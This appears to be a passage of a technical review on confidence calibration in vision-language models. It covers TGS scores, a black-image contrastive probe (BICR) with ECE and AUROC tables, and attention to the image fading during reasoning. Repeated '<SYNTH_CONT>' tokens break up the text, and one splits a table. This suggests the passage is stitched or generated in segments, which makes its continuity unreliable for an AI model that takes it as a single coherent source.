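Calibration training greatly improved ECE and AUROC, but confidence stopped depending on the model's own reasoning. The trained 4-billion-parameter model's TGS-self is negative but not distinguishable from zero, and its drop in TGS-pair is well within the margin of error. The ECE and AUROC figures come from Xiao and colleagues' evaluation, in which the results for the untrained models looked doubtful. In a separate comparison by Yang and colleagues, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 27.5 points and an AUROC of 0.66, so training may have helped less than the table suggests.

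A flawed text lowered confidence by only 5 to 8 points on average, partly because some flaws were hard to spot. When the team gave InternVL3.5-8B both versions of a text, it identified the flawed one 72% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A flaw in the description or the reasoning also leaves the correct answer unchanged, so high confidence is reasonable if the assistant checks the answer directly against the image.

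TGS-pair measures whether confidence follows the text, not whether it is accurate. A low value is most damaging for VL-Calibration's visual score. Across the methods and model sizes compared, confidence responded least to errors in the description.

Another limitation is that an outside model wrote the texts, and an assistant may treat them differently from its own. The main result held when two smaller Qwen models wrote the texts instead, with every average TGS-pair still below 10 points. The tests also cover essentially one family of models. The team also tested InternVL3.5-8B and found a TGS-self of 4.6 and a TGS-pair of 6.9, but that model is built on a Qwen3 language model.

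Two other tests, GQA and MM-Vet, come closer to measuring the effect of a shift. VL-Calibration was trained mostly on diagrams, charts and similar reasoning problems, whereas GQA contains questions about everyday photographs and MM-Vet tests combinations of visual skills.

| Test and model size | ECE, untrained | ECE, VL-Calibration | TGS-pair, untrained | TGS-pair, VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
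| MM-Vet, 4 billion | 31.7 | 35.2 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| MM-Vet, 8 billion | 40.5 | 34.4 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| GQA, 4 billion | 20.0 | 22.3 | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| GQA, 8 billion | 33.8 | 24.6 | 14.5 | 1.1 |

The trained models had an ECE of 8 to 12 points on the ten original tests, but 22 to 35 points here. One would expect this if they had mainly learned how often they are right on familiar kinds of problems. But the larger model's ECE improved with training on both tests, even though its TGS-pair fell almost to zero. A low TGS therefore doesn't reliably predict which model will be badly calibrated after a shift.

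### Comparing the real image with a black one

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, try to build the image into the confidence score itself. Their method, Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking (BICR), leaves the assistant unchanged and trains a probe, a small network that estimates confidence from the assistant's internal state:

1. The assistant reads a question with its image, and the method records the internal vector at the last token of the prompt, before the assistant writes anything.
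2. The assistant reads the same question with a black image of the same size, and the method records that vector too.
3. The probe turns each vector into a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. Training adjusts the probe to lower the loss below.

loss = cross-entropy + β × Brier score + λ × ranking penalty

The cross-entropy and Brier terms compare the confidence for the real image with whether the answer was right. For each correctly answered question, the ranking penalty is:

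ranking penalty = max(0, γ − (confidence with the real image − confidence with the black image))

If γ is 0.10 and the probe gives 0.80 with the real image and 0.75 with the black one, the penalty is 0.05. Once trained, the probe needs only the real image, so it takes little compute to run. However, it does not test whether a new answer depends on its image and can only apply whatever pattern it learned from the comparison.

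The team trained probes for five open assistants with 20,000 GQA questions. Their benchmark, VLCB, tests the probes on other GQA questions and on six datasets not used in training. One of these, POPE, contains questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The others cover medical images, financial charts, college subjects and open-ended conversation, and the four-option and ten-option forms of MMMU-Pro count as separate datasets.

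They compared BICR with seven other methods. P(I Know) is the same kind of probe trained without the black image or the Brier term. SAPLMA uses the internal state after the answer, InternalInspector uses every layer, and CCPS tests how easily small changes to the internal state affect the output. The remaining three use only prompts: P(True) prompts the assistant to judge whether its answer is true, Self-Probing prompts it to state its confidence, and Prompt Ensembles combines several prompts. In the table, "pooled" figures weight every question equally, and "by dataset" figures weight every dataset equally, excluding the open-ended one, which has only 60 questions. All figures are averages over the five assistants.

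| Method | ECE, pooled | AUROC, pooled | ECE, by dataset | AUROC, by dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | 7.1 | 0.79 | 13.8 | 0.68 |
| InternalInspector | 8.3 | 0.75 | 18.0 | 0.63 |
| P(I Know) | 9.3 | 0.77 | 21.3 | 0.68 |
| SAPLMA | 12.2 | 0.73 | 22.9 | 0.66 |
| CCPS | 15.3 | 0.63 | 28.7 | 0.59 |
| Prompt Ensembles | 18.5 | 0.60 | 35.6 | 0.56 |
| Self-Probing | 27.5 | 0.66 | 40.0 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 38.0 | 0.56 | 41.1 | 0.66 |

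BICR has the best pooled results, but 41% of the pooled questions come from GQA, the dataset used for training. When each dataset counts equally, BICR's lead in ECE grows and its lead over P(I Know) in AUROC disappears.

BICR's AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.68 when each dataset counts equally. Part of the higher figure probably comes from distinguishing easy groups of questions from hard ones, as in the pooled comparison of images and text.

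The results for a single assistant, Qwen3-VL-8B, show what happens away from the training data. The figures are ECE in points.

| Dataset | SAPLMA | P(I Know) | InternalInspector | BICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, used for training | 3.7 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 11.7 |
| POPE | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Medical images | 34.2 | 15.4 | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| Financial charts | 10.0 | 16.4 | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 32.0 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 6.3 |
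| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 40.1 | 41.5 | 19.7 | 12.5 |

SAPLMA and P(I Know) were well calibrated on GQA but had ECEs of 40 points or more on the ten-option exam questions. Both the images and the type of question changed, so either could have caused the worse calibration.

BICR's ECE stayed between 6 and 14 points. BICR was worse calibrated than the other three probes on GQA and POPE, which the assistant usually gets right, and better mainly on the exam questions, which the assistant often gets wrong. A probe that was less confident about everything would show the same pattern. On the ten-option questions, BICR's AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.67 for InternalInspector and 0.66 for P(I Know), so BICR was no better at picking out the wrong answers.

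The black image does contribute something, since removing the ranking penalty lowered BICR's pooled AUROC from 0.79 to 0.75. But the benefit depends heavily on the image being black. When the team retrained the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B with white, noisy, blurred or scrambled images instead, AUROC fell from 0.80 to between 0.68 and 0.72, below the 0.77 of P(I Know), which uses no blank image. If the penalty taught the probe to notice missing visual evidence, a white image should work about as well as a black one. Either the gain comes from something peculiar to black images, or the other runs had some fault.

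A model can answer correctly without using the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues swapped each image for a random one and checked whether the first token of the answer changed. It stayed the same for 30% of questions with Gemma-3-27B and for 63% with DeepSeek-VL2. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 73.5% of the questions where its first token stayed the same and on 65.9% of the others. Many questions have a likely answer whatever the picture shows. For example, "no" is usually the right answer to whether a photograph contains a zebra. High confidence in such answers can be well calibrated on ordinary photographs but too high on photographs from a zoo.

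The team also looked at confident mistakes among the answers that had not changed. BICR gave these mistakes an average confidence of 0.44 to 0.71, depending on the assistant, which was lower than any other trained probe's average. Some of this advantage may again come from BICR's lower confidence overall.

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can greatly alter the confidence read from an assistant even when its answer stays identical, as Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues showed in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026). Developers therefore need to test an assistant's confidence separately, even if its answers are stable when the image changes.

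### Attention that fades during reasoning

A model that reasons at length may draw on the image early and then rely on its own text. Raghu and Pandev (April 2026), in *Don't Blink*, tested this with three reasoning models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, GLM-4.6V-Flash and two Qwen3-VL models. They took 300 questions from each of three tests and had people draw boxes around the parts of each image needed for the answer. They measured each model's attention to those parts at seven points from the start of its reasoning to the end of its answer. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one.

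Attention to the relevant parts of the image fell by more than half in all nine combinations of model and test. Some of this drop is expected because attention weights add up to 1 over all earlier tokens, so the image's share tends to shrink as the text grows. A model may also have already extracted the necessary information from the image.

To find out when the loss matters, Raghu and Pandev fitted a model of whether an answer is right:

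log-odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁E + b₂V + b₃(E × V) + b₄L

E is the average entropy of the token probabilities over the whole response, V is the attention to the image during reasoning, and L is the length of the response, each measured relative to its average. When the model is unusually certain and attends unusually little to the image, E and V are both negative, so their product is positive. A negative b₃ means that such answers are riskier than the separate effects of certainty and attention would imply.

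On the academic questions of MMMU-Pro, b₃ was −0.41 for GLM and −0.61 for the larger Qwen model, both statistically significant. On MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, b₃ was close to zero or slightly positive. A likely reason is that a model can read the numbers off a MathVista diagram once and then do arithmetic, while other questions require it to keep checking the picture.

They tried using attention to the image to catch confident mistakes. Their filter first accepted the answers with the lowest entropy, then rejected the 5% of these with the least attention to the image, and then relaxed the entropy threshold until it again accepted 90% of all answers. For GLM, the error rate among accepted answers fell by 1.9 points on MMMU-Pro but rose by 1.9 points on MathVista. Across 18 tests in which the filter was fitted on one dataset and used on another, the attention check helped in 6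 and hurt in 12. Before using the check on a new task, a developer would need to know whether the task requires the model to keep attending to the image. These measurements also don't show whether making the model attend to the image for longer would prevent the mistakes.
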